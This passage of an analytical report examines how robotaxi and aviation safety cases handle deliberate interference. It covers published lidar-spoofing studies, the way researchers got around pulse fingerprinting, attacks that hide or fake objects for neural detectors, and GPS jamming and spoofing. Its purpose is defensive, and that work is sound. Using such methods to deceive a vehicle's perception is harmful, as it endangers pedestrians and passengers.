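| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |

The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but the figures show no effect between 20 and 30 metres, where a car at this speed has to start braking.

In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by self-driving software hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. The vehicle was travelling at 5 km/h and used a first-generation lidar, whereas a person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence for each part of a dangerous attack on a modern taxi than for the complete attack.

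Sato and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could recognise the attack by its unusual scatter of points, which "should not be hard", and slow down. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. Both can be right, because software may recognise that part of the scan is noise without knowing which points are real. The scatter could then serve as an SPI and a reason to slow down, but the taxi would still need another sensor to find the pedestrian.

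Other researchers have since extended the problem beyond hidden and phantom objects. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrates that false laser returns can corrupt a moving vehicle's estimate of its position and push it off its planned path. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks with ordinary flat mirrors, which redirect the lidar's own beams and can make objects appear or disappear. It tests the effects on driving in simulation. A mirror needs no electronics, so a safety case that assumes attackers need a laser to spoof lidar would be out of date.

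### Five steps after publication

Suppose the taxi's lidar uses fingerprinting, and the developer cited the 2024 results to claim that nobody at the roadside can make the lidar miss a pedestrian. When the 2025 study appears, the developer should work through five steps.

1. Decide whether the attack applies. The roadside system needs a flat, straight road, a known lidar height and some knowledge of the scan timing. The taxi uses such roads, and the assumed attackers can buy the same lidar to study it. The review by Zhang and colleagues sets out further conditions. An attack that hides an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates sensor fusion and the effect is persistent and close to the target. The equipment is costly and may exceed the assumed $10,000, but this is a weak reason to stop because the price could fall.

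2. Find the affected claims and assumptions. The study contradicts the claim about the lidar. The claim that other sensors will find a pedestrian whom the camera misses also depends on it, as does the limit of 1 missed approach in 5,850. If the safety case links each claim to its evidence, an engineer can find these by following the links from the 2024 results.

3. Reproduce the attack on a test track, with the taxi's own lidar and software. The testers should also measure how often the taxi misses the dummy without an attack, since the AT128 results are hard to interpret without that comparison. If the first attempt fails, they should ask the researchers for help before concluding that the taxi is immune.

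4. Restrict operation or change the design. The developer shouldn't wait for the track results if the attack could already hurt someone. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lower speeds to closing areas with geofences and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. How quickly the developer must act depends on the number of vehicles and the increase in risk.

5. Reassess the safety case. The developer revises the claims, the attacker assumption and the SPIs, and gives the independent assessor the new evidence. The restriction should stay until the revised argument supports removing it.

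The published figures for the lidar without fingerprinting give a rough idea of how much a lower speed would help. At 50 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement between 20 and 30 metres. The taxi needs 23 metres to stop from that speed, so its lidar would probably detect the pedestrian too late. At 30 km/h, the taxi needs only 10 metres to stop. At that speed, the attack succeeded in 78% of measurements between 10 and 20 metres, and the lidar would record 12 frames over this distance. If misses were independent, it would miss the pedestrian in all 12 frames about 5% of the time.

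This is a large improvement for a change the operator can make the same day. But 5% is far more than 1 in 5,850, and real misses tend to occur together. The developer would still have to show that the cameras and radar detect the pedestrian, or keep the taxis away from crossings where the attack is feasible.

### Who needs to know

Researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a weakness privately, give the company time to respond, and then publish. Sato and colleagues notified well-known companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles before publishing the 2025 study. The researchers couldn't know whether those companies' vehicles had their own defences.

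Warning only the vehicle developer may not be enough, because the weakness may be in a lidar from a supplier that also sells to other companies. The supplier has to be told too, and it has to tell its other customers. The developer can help by publishing a contact address for researchers and deciding in advance who passes reports on to suppliers.

The supplier may be unable to fix the problem quickly. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses for each measurement, but eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting the power among N pulses reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of its original value. Going from two pulses to eight would halve the taxi's detection range. This limit is much harder to resolve during a short period of secrecy than an ordinary software bug.

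The people who run the fleet need to know about a new attack as soon as the safety engineers do, because they can slow the taxis down. UL 4600 doesn't require the developer to tell anyone outside the company, although laws on vehicle defects may require a report to a regulator.

Publication helps attackers as well as developers. The code, data and hardware designs from the 2024 study are public, including those for the improved spoofer. Other researchers can check the results, but attackers also have less to work out. Early warnings are often public too. A preliminary paper on the attack against fingerprinting appeared at a vehicle-security symposium in 2024, the year before the full study, so a developer who read only the main conferences would have lost months of preparation.

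### Retesting after a model update

Retraining the taxi's detector may invalidate earlier attack tests, even if the network's design stays the same. In the 2024 study, Sato and colleagues tested versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on five datasets. They simulated phantom cars with the errors that timing randomisation causes. The attack's average success rate was 10% against the version from Apollo, a self-driving platform, and 16% against the one trained on Waymo's public dataset, but 90% against the one trained on data from Lyft and 100% against the one trained on nuScenes, another public dataset.

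The order was roughly reversed for attacks that hide real cars. The Lyft and nuScenes versions could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, so it was hard to hide a real car from them but easy to make them detect a phantom one. Retraining the taxi's detector to find partly hidden pedestrians may therefore also make the taxi brake for more phantoms, so the developer has to repeat the tests for both kinds of attack.

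Repeating the track tests in full is often impractical. The 17,525 runs needed to support the limit of 1 in 5,850 would take more than 800 hours, and the developer may update the software every month. A shorter test can detect a large change. If the new detector raises an attack's success rate to 10%, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one success. If the rate rises to only 1%, which is still about 60 times the limit, the chance is 26%.

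The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of runs. An object designed to deceive the old detector may fail against the new one only because its pattern no longer fits, so the testers should redesign at least some of the attacks for each new model. For small updates, the developer could instead argue that the change doesn't affect perception, but this argument will rarely work for a retrained network, because nobody can tell from its weights what has changed. Protections that don't depend on the detector, such as the 30 km/h limit at crossings, remain useful after every update.

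### Safety cases that update automatically

Ratiu and colleagues trace the idea of a "dynamic safety case" to Denney, Pai and Habli, who proposed it in 2015 as a way to assure safety throughout a system's life. Weyns and colleagues later defined a continuous process that gathers evidence from the running system and updates the safety case when necessary. According to Ratiu and colleagues, this early research doesn't explain how to choose monitors, respond to a violation or link it to a claim. Their argument structure is meant to fill part of that gap. Automating the process is still a long-term goal.

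Software could already do some of the routine work for the taxi, such as comparing each SPI with its threshold, marking the claims that depend on it, and flagging test reports for a detector version no longer in use. The first step after a new attack is published would be much harder to automate. A program could find the word "fingerprinting" in a new paper and in the safety case, but an engineer would still have to notice that, in the AT128 test, the detector missed the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres about as often without an attack as with one.

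The developer should also be careful about letting software change how the fleet operates. If three sensor disagreements automatically close a crossing, anyone who can cause three can close it. An automatic speed limit is safer because a false alarm then delays passengers only slightly while an engineer checks what happened.

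## What do developers' published safety cases say about deliberate interference?

Aurora, Waymo and Zoox have each described how they build a safety case, but none has published the complete argument and its evidence. Of the three, Aurora gives the most detail about deliberate harm, though mostly about people breaking into computers. A developer may have to revise its safety case when researchers publish a new attack on lidar, but people outside the company usually don't see either version.

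### Aurora's framework

Aurora develops driverless lorries. In August 2021 it published a Safety Case Framework, a general set of claims from which it selects those that apply to a particular vehicle, ODD and kind of operation. Aurora (2021) released the top four levels of claims and explained that it was developing the evidence internally. On a page that Aurora updated in January 2023, the top claim is "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it:

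- G1, Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- G2, Fail-Safe: it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- G3, Continuously Improving: the company evaluates and resolves the safety problems it identifies.
- G4, Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe "in case of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events".
- G5, Trustworthy: the company as a whole deserves trust.

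In Aurora's safety case, deliberate interference belongs mainly under G4. *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (Aurora, 2021) acknowledges that the company's vehicles will meet "malicious actors" and describes this branch as showing that the vehicles can withstand "intentional misuse and abuse". *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), a conference paper from Aurora, adds that the cybersecurity claims "mostly reside" here. Aurora therefore places security in the same hierarchy as its claims about braking and perception.

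The individual claims are narrower than this description suggests. *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), published by the Chinese electronics journal 电子技术应用, contains a bilingual copy of the 2021 list. The list has 26 claims beneath G4. Nine are about limiting harm during and after a collision, for example by giving the emergency services the information they need. Seven are about misuse, including three on insider threats. The other ten are about "cyber intrusion" and cover an inventory of assets, a threat analysis, monitoring, defences, and corrections after an intrusion.

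The object beside the crossing doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. The person who puts it there hasn't broken into a computer and isn't an insider. "Misuse" might cover the act, but this person isn't using the vehicle. The 2021 list has no separate claim for physical attacks, although UL 4600's scope lists them separately from misuse and abuse.

Two claims under G1 come closer. One is that the sensors provide "acceptably correct, complete, and current data". That claim could be true even while the object hides a pedestrian from the detector, because the camera may still record the scene perfectly. The other is that the design of the perception system is "suitably robust". This is broad enough to cover the object, but by Adelard's rule it isn't yet a proper claim, because nobody has specified what the system is robust against.

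Beuse and Lieu explain that Aurora chose general wording so that it could update its practices without rewriting the argument. For example, Aurora claims to review the prevailing industry standards but doesn't name any, so it can drop one that becomes outdated. The same reasoning could justify not naming specific attacks, since researchers keep inventing new ones. General wording works well inside the company, where engineers can look at the evidence beneath each claim. Outsiders see only "suitably robust", and can't tell whether Aurora tested its perception against fog, laser pulses or both.

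### Aurora's 2025 safety report

Aurora published its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) as it prepared to run lorries without human operators between Dallas and Houston. In the cybersecurity chapter, Aurora states that it has integrated its security work into the safety case and considers "all functional areas" of its technology to be potential targets. Those areas surely include perception. Aurora then uses a threat assessment to identify and rank the threats and set security requirements.

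The defences in that chapter concern software, accounts and communications:

- Aurora signs its software, and the vehicle checks each update before activating it.
- The onboard computer starts in a trusted state.
- Only a controlled process can switch on autonomous driving.
- Remote staff communicate with the lorry over protected channels.
- Few people have privileged access.
- Software on the vehicle and elsewhere looks for security incidents.

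These are sensible protections against forged commands and stolen passwords, but none of them would stop someone from pointing a laser at the lidar.

Aurora connects security and safety in the lorry as well as in the documents. Its intrusion detection is linked to the system that handles faults, so a serious alarm can make the lorry pull over as a broken part would. If the security team wrote such a rule alone, it could stop a vehicle on a railway crossing. Aurora reduces this danger by having the lorry drive, if possible, to a preselected place off the highway.

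The chapter on misuse is harder to reconcile with the 2021 description. Aurora now defines misuse as "usage in a way that was not intended" and divides foreseeable misuse into usability errors and system design errors. It attributes usability errors to causes like inexperience, oversight and fatigue, and its remedies include training and access controls. The chapter covers mistakes, not deliberate acts such as throwing eggs. Aurora may well address intentional abuse elsewhere in its private safety case.

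Some of the lorry's ordinary equipment would help whether or not the interference was deliberate. When rain or dust fouls a sensor, the lorry detects this, cleans the lens with compressed air and washer fluid, and pulls over if that isn't enough. Aurora's long-range lidar, FirstLight, is designed to respond only to its own signals, which reduces interference from the sun and other lidars. This may also make false returns harder to inject. Manufacturers added pulse fingerprinting to other lidars for a similar reason, but Sato and colleagues later found a way around it. Aurora would need to test FirstLight against hostile signals before claiming that it resists them.

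In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD spent two months auditing Aurora's safety management system, its procedures for finding risks and deciding what to do about them. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff including the chief executive, and concluded that Aurora exceeded industry guidance. This is good evidence that somebody at Aurora would take responsibility for a laser attack once the company knew about it, but not evidence of how the lorry would behave during one.

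Aurora also mentions "periodic external assessments" of security, but doesn't name the assessors or report their findings. Its outside Safety Advisory Board has five members, whose listed careers are in aviation, trucking and road safety. An expert on attacking perception systems would be a useful addition to the board.

### Waymo's methods

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case but does not present the case itself. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones, which broadly correspond to how the vehicle is built, how it drives and how the company runs the service. It then sets acceptance criteria and uses safety performance indicators to judge whether the system meets them. The claims appear in tables,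 in ordinary language.

The executive summary and table of contents do not mention cybersecurity or tampering, but this is weak evidence that Waymo ignores them. Its three classes sort hazards by where they arise, and a camera blinded by egg is equally dangerous whether the cause was deliberate or accidental. Security-informed safety works similarly, provided that analysts look for hostile causes as well as accidental ones. Favarò and colleagues also refer to an earlier paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), for the methods that produce the evidence, so details of security testing are unlikely to appear in an outline of the argument.

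Waymo's safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatching, rider support, roadside assistance and remote assistance, as well as the driving system. This scope is helpful because when someone climbs onto the roof of a taxi, the outcome depends at least as much on the support staff as on the pedestrian detector.

Favarò and colleagues hope that publishing their approach will ease a common worry that companies write safety cases after the fact and include only favourable results. Publication helps, since Waymo would find it awkward to depart from a method it has already announced. But the public still can't check whether the evidence includes a red team's successful attacks.

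Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) addressed the decision to approve a deployment. In a post about its approach, Waymo (2025) describes twelve criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and notes that the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case. According to a longer extract in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the criteria help ensure that the system "mitigates known risks" and that monitoring can catch new ones. Each criterion also contributes to the larger safety case, which contains further evidence.

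The division into known and new risks is useful for deliberate interference. The first egg thrown at a taxi in Denver might count as a new risk. After about 30, the risk is plainly known, and Waymo should have to show that it has mitigated the risk before approving the next deployment there. An attack that exists only in a research paper is harder to classify, because a safety engineer who reads the security literature would call it known, but one who relies on fleet records would not have heard of it.

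### Zoox's single number

Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It published its safety case framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints the company's article about the framework.

Zoox adds up the risks from its driving software, vehicle and operations to estimate how many miles the fleet will drive per collision, injury and death. The estimate must meet a target based on human crash records before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. The target is to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but the article gives neither the target figure nor the fleet's estimated result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that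 Zoox relies on analysis because it has driven only three million miles, compared with more than a hundred million for Waymo.

In the article, Zoox describes the causes it addresses as "random and systemic causes of faults and design errors". It does not mention cybersecurity, vandalism or any other deliberate act. However, the article only summarises a longer framework document, and Zoox is evidently working on the subject. In a job advert from the same month, *Product Security Engineer* (2026), Zoox seeks someone to quantify "security related safety risks" with its safety teams. The advert suggests that Zoox intends to measure attacks in the same terms as other risks, though it is weaker evidence that the company has already done so.

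Adding attacks to the total would be difficult. Zoox's simulations already search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, roughly as an attacker would, but Zoox then weights the results by how often its fleet encounters those conditions. As with the jammed radar, if somebody stages a rare scene every day, the old weight becomes wrong even though the taxi's software hasn't changed.

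Zoox recognises part of this problem, saying that a measure based on severity and likelihood is not sufficient for rare situations in which the taxi has to avoid a collision. It has a separate set of simulated tests for these situations, and the taxi must do at least as well as a typical human driver. Zoox could add staged scenes to this set, and the result would not depend on how often people attack. Zoox also uses closed courses to test scenes that are difficult for perception, and engineers could put a real object beside a real crossing there.

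The taxi also has a separate collision checker, with its own perception and algorithms, that examines each planned path and can intervene. An object designed to deceive the main detector might not deceive the checker. Zoox would need to test the taxi with objects designed to deceive both before relying on this protection.

Motional, another developer of driverless vehicles, has published a voluntary self-assessment instead of a safety case. Its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a single Safety Review Board of company leaders that oversees cybersecurity, operations and product design. A shared board makes it more likely that somebody notices a conflict between safety and security, but doesn't ensure that a security finding changes any safety claim.

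### The documents compared

The table covers Aurora's 2021 claims and its 2025 chapters on cybersecurity and misuse, the summary and contents list of Waymo's 2023 paper, and Zoox's 2026 article.

| Question | Aurora | Waymo, in Favarò and colleagues | Zoox, in CleanTechnica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is security inside the safety case? | Yes | It has no heading of its own, but the hazard classes could include it | Not mentioned |
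| Do they name deception of sensors? | No | No | No |
| Do they describe an attacker? | Insiders and intruders, with no limits on knowledge, money or time | No | No |
| Do they give evidence about attacks? | They describe processes and defences but give no test results | No, since the paper is about methods | No |
| Has anyone outside assessed it? | TÜV SÜD audited the safety management system, and unnamed outsiders assess security | The summary reports no outside assessment | The article reports none, and Axios notes that the framework is not an independent certification |

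A "no" in this table applies only to the public text, and the company's private safety case may be far larger. In slides about the framework, Aurora (2024) counts 460 claims, 79 of them under Resilient. The 2021 list had 26 under that heading, so more than 50 of the later Resilient claims are either new or from levels that Aurora had not published. Some may well deal with lasers or altered signs. Aurora also describes thousands of pieces of evidence behind the claims, and an outsider can't judge the company's testing without seeing the relevant evidence.

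Companies have good reasons to keep test results secret, but those reasons don't apply to naming attacks. Researchers have published work on lidar spoofing for years, so a developer that wrote "we consider false laser returns" would tell an attacker nothing new. The failure to name attacks is therefore more concerning than the secrecy about results.

Beuse and Lieu believe that every company building this technology should openly share its safety case. They oppose making safety cases compulsory, because companies might then treat them as a box-ticking exercise. This worry is reasonable, and the cybersecurity plan in H.R. 7390 shows how easily a legal requirement can end up describing paperwork. But when publication is voluntary, each company decides what to leave out, and all three have so far published much more about ordinary driving than about hostile people.

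### Which recorded attacks would the claims cover?

The eggings in Denver and the assault on the taxi in East Hollywood both involved Waymo vehicles, but they are a fair test of any of these developers' promises.

The published material covers thrown eggs best. Aurora's lorries detect and clean fouled sensors, and Zoox mentions a sensor-clearing system that it treats like a windscreen wiper. But a cleaning system mostly deals with a single egg, and the problem in Denver was repeated attacks by one man. Zoox addresses this better by saying that it may restrict, pause or ground its operations if "a series of repeated events" creates an unacceptable risk, though it does not commit to doing so.

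The man tearing parts off the roof is a harder case. Beuse and Lieu list a damaged sensor as an example of what the Fail-Safe branch covers, so Aurora's claims clearly include the damage. In its 2025 report, Aurora argues that a single cause is very unlikely to disable both a component and its backup. This is true of wear, but a man with a hammer is a single cause that can break several sensors in a minute. An analysis of random failures would greatly underestimate the risk of losing both.

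A safety case also needs a different argument for how the vehicle responds to deliberate damage. Aurora's 2021 list includes a claim that the manoeuvres a vehicle uses to respond to a fault are "reasonably low in risk". Pulling off the road usually meets this condition when a tyre bursts, but not when somebody is standing on the roof and could fall under the wheels.

A person can also block a taxi by standing in front of it. The taxi stops because its perception system correctly detects the person. Under Zoox's main measure, a blocked junction would count only if it led to a collision, injury or death. Aurora has a more suitable claim, which is that unplanned manoeuvres to reach a minimal-risk state are "sufficiently" infrequent. Someone could make that claim false by forcing enough of these manoeuvres, without breaking anything, so Aurora would have to count those with hostile causes as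 well as those caused by faults.

The published wording is weakest on attempts to deceive sensors, which neither recorded attack involved. Aurora could close much of this gap by adding a claim under "Resilient" in its published safety case that the vehicle remains acceptably safe when people outside it alter the scene or send false signals to its sensors. The claim would reveal no weakness, and regulators and other outsiders could ask to see the evidence for that specific promise.

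## How does aviation argue against spoofing and intentional interference?

Aurora can choose whether to publish a claim about hostile people and whether to show anyone the evidence, but an airliner's manufacturer must satisfy a government regulator before the aircraft carries passengers. Aviation also has years of experience with real interference against one sensor, the satellite-positioning receiver, so its records show how well such an argument works in service.

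### Severity classes and probability targets

An airworthiness engineer starts with failure conditions, which are the effects that failures can have on the aircraft and the people in it. One example is a cockpit display that shows the wrong altitude. The engineer classes each condition by severity, which determines how rare it must be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, standardised the criteria for these assessments on large aeroplanes in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in effect since 26 September 2024. The conventional targets are as follows.

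| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a badly overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins and more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |

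Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so the development level instead requires the manufacturer to follow stricter procedures as the severity rises, with the most reviews and tests at level A. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

The probability targets suit parts that fail at random. Suppose an aircraft has two satellite receivers and each fails once in 10,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But a jammer on the ground overpowers the signal at both receivers at once, so the second receiver gives no protection against it.

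EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, partly addresses interference in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on safety assessments. The guidance includes the condition of navigation services among the external events that engineers must consider, such as lightning and bird strikes, but it excludes sabotage. Engineers therefore have to consider the loss of a satellite signal, but not deliberate jamming.

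### The security process

Aircraft manufacturers address deliberate attacks in a separate process, linked to the safety assessment by the severity classes. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European aviation standards bodies, jointly publish the documents for this process. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) defines it, DO-356A (ED-203A) describes methods for carrying it out, and DO-355 (ED-204) covers aircraft already in service.

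EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts these documents as a way to comply with its rules, though a manufacturer may propose another. The manufacturer has to:

1. describe the security environment, including assumptions about outside organisations;
2. identify the assets that need protection and the paths an attacker could take to them;
3. work out how an attack on each asset would affect safety;
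4. evaluate the remaining threat, given the protections already in place;
5. decide whether the risk is acceptable, and if not, add protections and evaluate again.

The risk in the last step combines the severity of the effect with the difficulty of the attack, so aviation doesn't have to estimate how often people will attack. ISO/SAE 21434 also avoids this estimate for cars. The acceptable risk also depends on the type of aircraft. EASA explains that a threat with a major effect might be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter.

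EASA expects the manufacturer to check its protections through analysis, robustness tests, inspections and reviews. It requires tests from an adversary's point of view only "when necessary". A manufacturer can decide to skip these tests, but the regulator can reject that decision. Under UL 4600, by contrast, a taxi developer may only have to persuade one of its own employees.

### Where jamming and false signals fall

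The security process covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The original DO-326, in the scope text reproduced on GlobalSpec, defines this as human actions that could affect the aircraft by accessing, using, disrupting or modifying its electronic information or interfaces without authorisation. The definition includes malware and the "logical effects" of external systems on the aircraft, but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. GlobalSpec's text of ED-202, the European version, has the same exclusions.

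The FAA uses almost the same definition in its proposed security rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). The proposed rule excludes both physical attacks and jamming, although one footnote treats jamming as an example of a physical attack and the main text lists the two separately. The FAA also excludes people who cut wires, contaminate fuel or sabotage maintenance, and explains that other federal agencies deal with them.

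False satellite signals are harder to classify. The FAA lists digital data from GPS among the possible sources of vulnerability, and a forged position message seems a good example of an external system's logical effect. On this reading, spoofing is in scope but jamming is not. A manufacturer could reply that a spoofer only transmits radio waves, without gaining access to anything on board. The reply is stronger if the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late, because the data in them is then unaltered. Neither the definition nor the FAA's list names spoofing.

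This boundary is nearly the opposite of UL 4600's. It makes sense at an airport, where fences, screening and staff passes keep most people away from the aircraft. A taxi developer who copied the definition would exclude the man on the roof in East Hollywood and the radar jammer, and could argue that the object beside the crossing was also out of scope.

### Current rules in the United States and Europe

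The United States still has no general security rule for aircraft designs. Instead, the FAA has written special conditions, which are rules for a single design, starting with the Boeing 787. They generally require the manufacturer to keep unauthorised people out of the aircraft's systems, prevent malicious changes, and set up procedures to maintain this protection in service.

The FAA issued 68 special conditions for cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022. On 21 August 2024, it proposed replacing most of them with one standard for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FAA therefore still issues special conditions. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* (2026) describes one that took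 effect on 18 June 2026, for a business jet that Honeywell is fitting with new connected systems.

Europe moved faster, with EASA adding security provisions to its specifications for large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines, propellers and other equipment in a decision of 1 July 2020. It also amended its guidance for small aeroplanes. The FAA considers its existing rules for small aeroplanes and helicopters sufficient, though manufacturers can use a voluntary method, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2025).

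The European Union has since extended these duties from aircraft to organisations such as airlines, airports and manufacturers. The rules, known as Part-IS, are set out in two regulations that began to apply on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. EASA's supporting guidance, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025), derives the acceptable level of security risk from aviation safety risk, so an organisation can't call a risk acceptable just because it could afford the financial loss.

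### How common satellite interference has become

Latvia's air navigation provider recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). It recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than in the same period of 2025. The provider thinks the war in Ukraine is the most likely cause.

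A manufacturer that used the 2022 figure to predict how often interference would occur over Latvia would have been wrong by a factor of 49 three years later, even though the aircraft had not changed.

Worldwide figures are less consistent. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation body, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. It also cites a separate workgroup's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since one counts recorded events and the other estimates flights, but they show how much the total depends on who is counting and how. More recently, the researcher Benoit Figuet estimated that about 900 flights a day are affected (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*).

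That number is far outside the range assumed for the severity classes. Suppose airlines make 100,000 flights a day, averaging two hours each. If 900 of those flights are affected, that is about one per 220 flight hours. If a wrong or missing satellite position were classed as a major failure condition, this rate would be about 450 times the target. The average also understates the risk on routes near a war, where crews may encounter interference regularly.

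### What false signals do in the cockpit

Satellite signals are so weak when they reach an aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. The aircraft then calculates a false position or time. On the pilots' map, the aircraft may jump miles from its real path, or appear to be somewhere else while waiting on the runway.

The error spreads because many systems use the same signal. Hunt lists clocks, weather radar and passenger Wi-Fi among those affected. The most alarming effect is on the ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If the false position is close to a mountain, the system can issue a pull-up warning even though the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

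Pilots sometimes respond by switching off the terrain alerts. This normally leaves the older warnings on, which use a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground directly, but the crew loses the advance warning of high ground ahead. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that the false warnings are becoming normal and that pilots may stop trusting critical safety systems. A crew that has heard twenty false warnings over the Black Sea might hesitate at a real one weeks later, far from any spoofer. A count of crashes during interference would not include a crash caused this way.

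In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes a 2022 spoofing incident around Dallas airport that confused air traffic controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. The same year, jamming at Denver reduced the accuracy of aircraft navigation and affected onboard safety systems.

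GAO's July report nevertheless notes that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that pilots use to fly and monitor an aircraft. Both statements can be true only if "cyberattack" there excludes false signals that change what the avionics show. Yet GAO calls spoofing and jamming cyberattacks in its account of Dallas and Denver. A robotaxi company could likewise report that nobody had ever hacked its fleet, even if people blinded its cameras every week.

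### Bulletins, procedures and equipment

The quickest response was to tell crews what to expect. EASA issued a safety bulletin on satellite-navigation outages, SIB 2022-02, in March 2022 and has revised it several times as spoofing spread. The FAA followed with a safety alert for operators, SAFO 24002, in January 2024, and Hunt cites a 2026 FAA resource guide. Crews compare the satellite position with other sources, disconnect the clocks from GPS, and fall back on inertial navigation and ground transmitters.

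Manufacturers have begun to collect better evidence. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase strategy that uses an event monitor to log the symptoms of interference and the aircraft's location at the time. The log resembles a safety performance indicator for the taxi. Boeing can use it to learn which systems malfunction under real interference and to find effects that nobody thought to test.

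Changing the equipment takes much longer. The FAA has signed a rule requiring radio altimeters that tolerate interference from new wireless services on nearby frequencies. AVweb's *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines* reports that airlines have until 30 December 2030 to comply and most other affected aircraft until 31 October 2034. Each replacement in an aeroplane costs an estimated $80,000 to $120,000. The rule shows that a regulator can set a tolerance standard for a sensor and make owners meet it, but the interference it covers comes from wireless companies, which transmit on known frequencies and don't try to defeat the altimeter. Researchers found a way around lidar fingerprinting within about a year, so a retrofit that takes four to eight years would be a poor defence against a deliberate attacker.

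Monitoring from the ground is also incomplete. In September, a second report with the same title, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not completed the risk and mitigation assessments needed to address them. The FAA also did not have real-time detection for every threat to radio signals, so it generally investigated incidents only after somebody reported them. Officials blamed tight budgets. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and the FAA arranged to meet in October 2026 with possible suppliers of a nationwide detection system, according to AVweb's *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System*. The agency has not announced when it will deploy one.

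The July report had found that the FAA's certification process, including the proposed rule, matched all the key security practices GAO identified. The difference between the two reports' findings is consistent with the definition of an electronic interaction. Aviation has a mature process for attacks that clearly meet that definition, but a much less complete one for attacks that are borderline or fall outside it.

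### Machine learning

Satellite receivers calculate a position from known equations, so their behaviour under attack is weak evidence of how a neural network would behave. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024, covers systems that assist pilots or work alongside them. In it, EASA asks manufacturers to identify machine-learning security risks that could affect safety, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause an error, reduce those risks, and check that the measures work. EASA also asks for evidence that the trained model is stable and robust. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

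SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It focuses on the development process and will probably rely on DO-326A and its companion documents to address hostile inputs.

That would leave a gap that a taxi developer should recognise. Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to help find the runway when landing, and somebody lays out lights in a field to imitate a runway. The security team could exclude the lights because they don't interact with the aircraft's electronics in any ordinary sense. The machine-learning team would test for them only if it had included fake runways in its range of inputs. This is the same problem as the object beside the crossing, and aviation's published standards don't clearly assign it to anyone.

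### What carries over to the taxi

Much of aviation's resilience to spoofing comes from its pilots and controllers. Two trained pilots can notice that the map is wrong, and a controller with radar can tell them where they are. A driverless taxi has neither pilots nor a controller, though a remote operator could do part of the controller's job by checking a stopped taxi's position.

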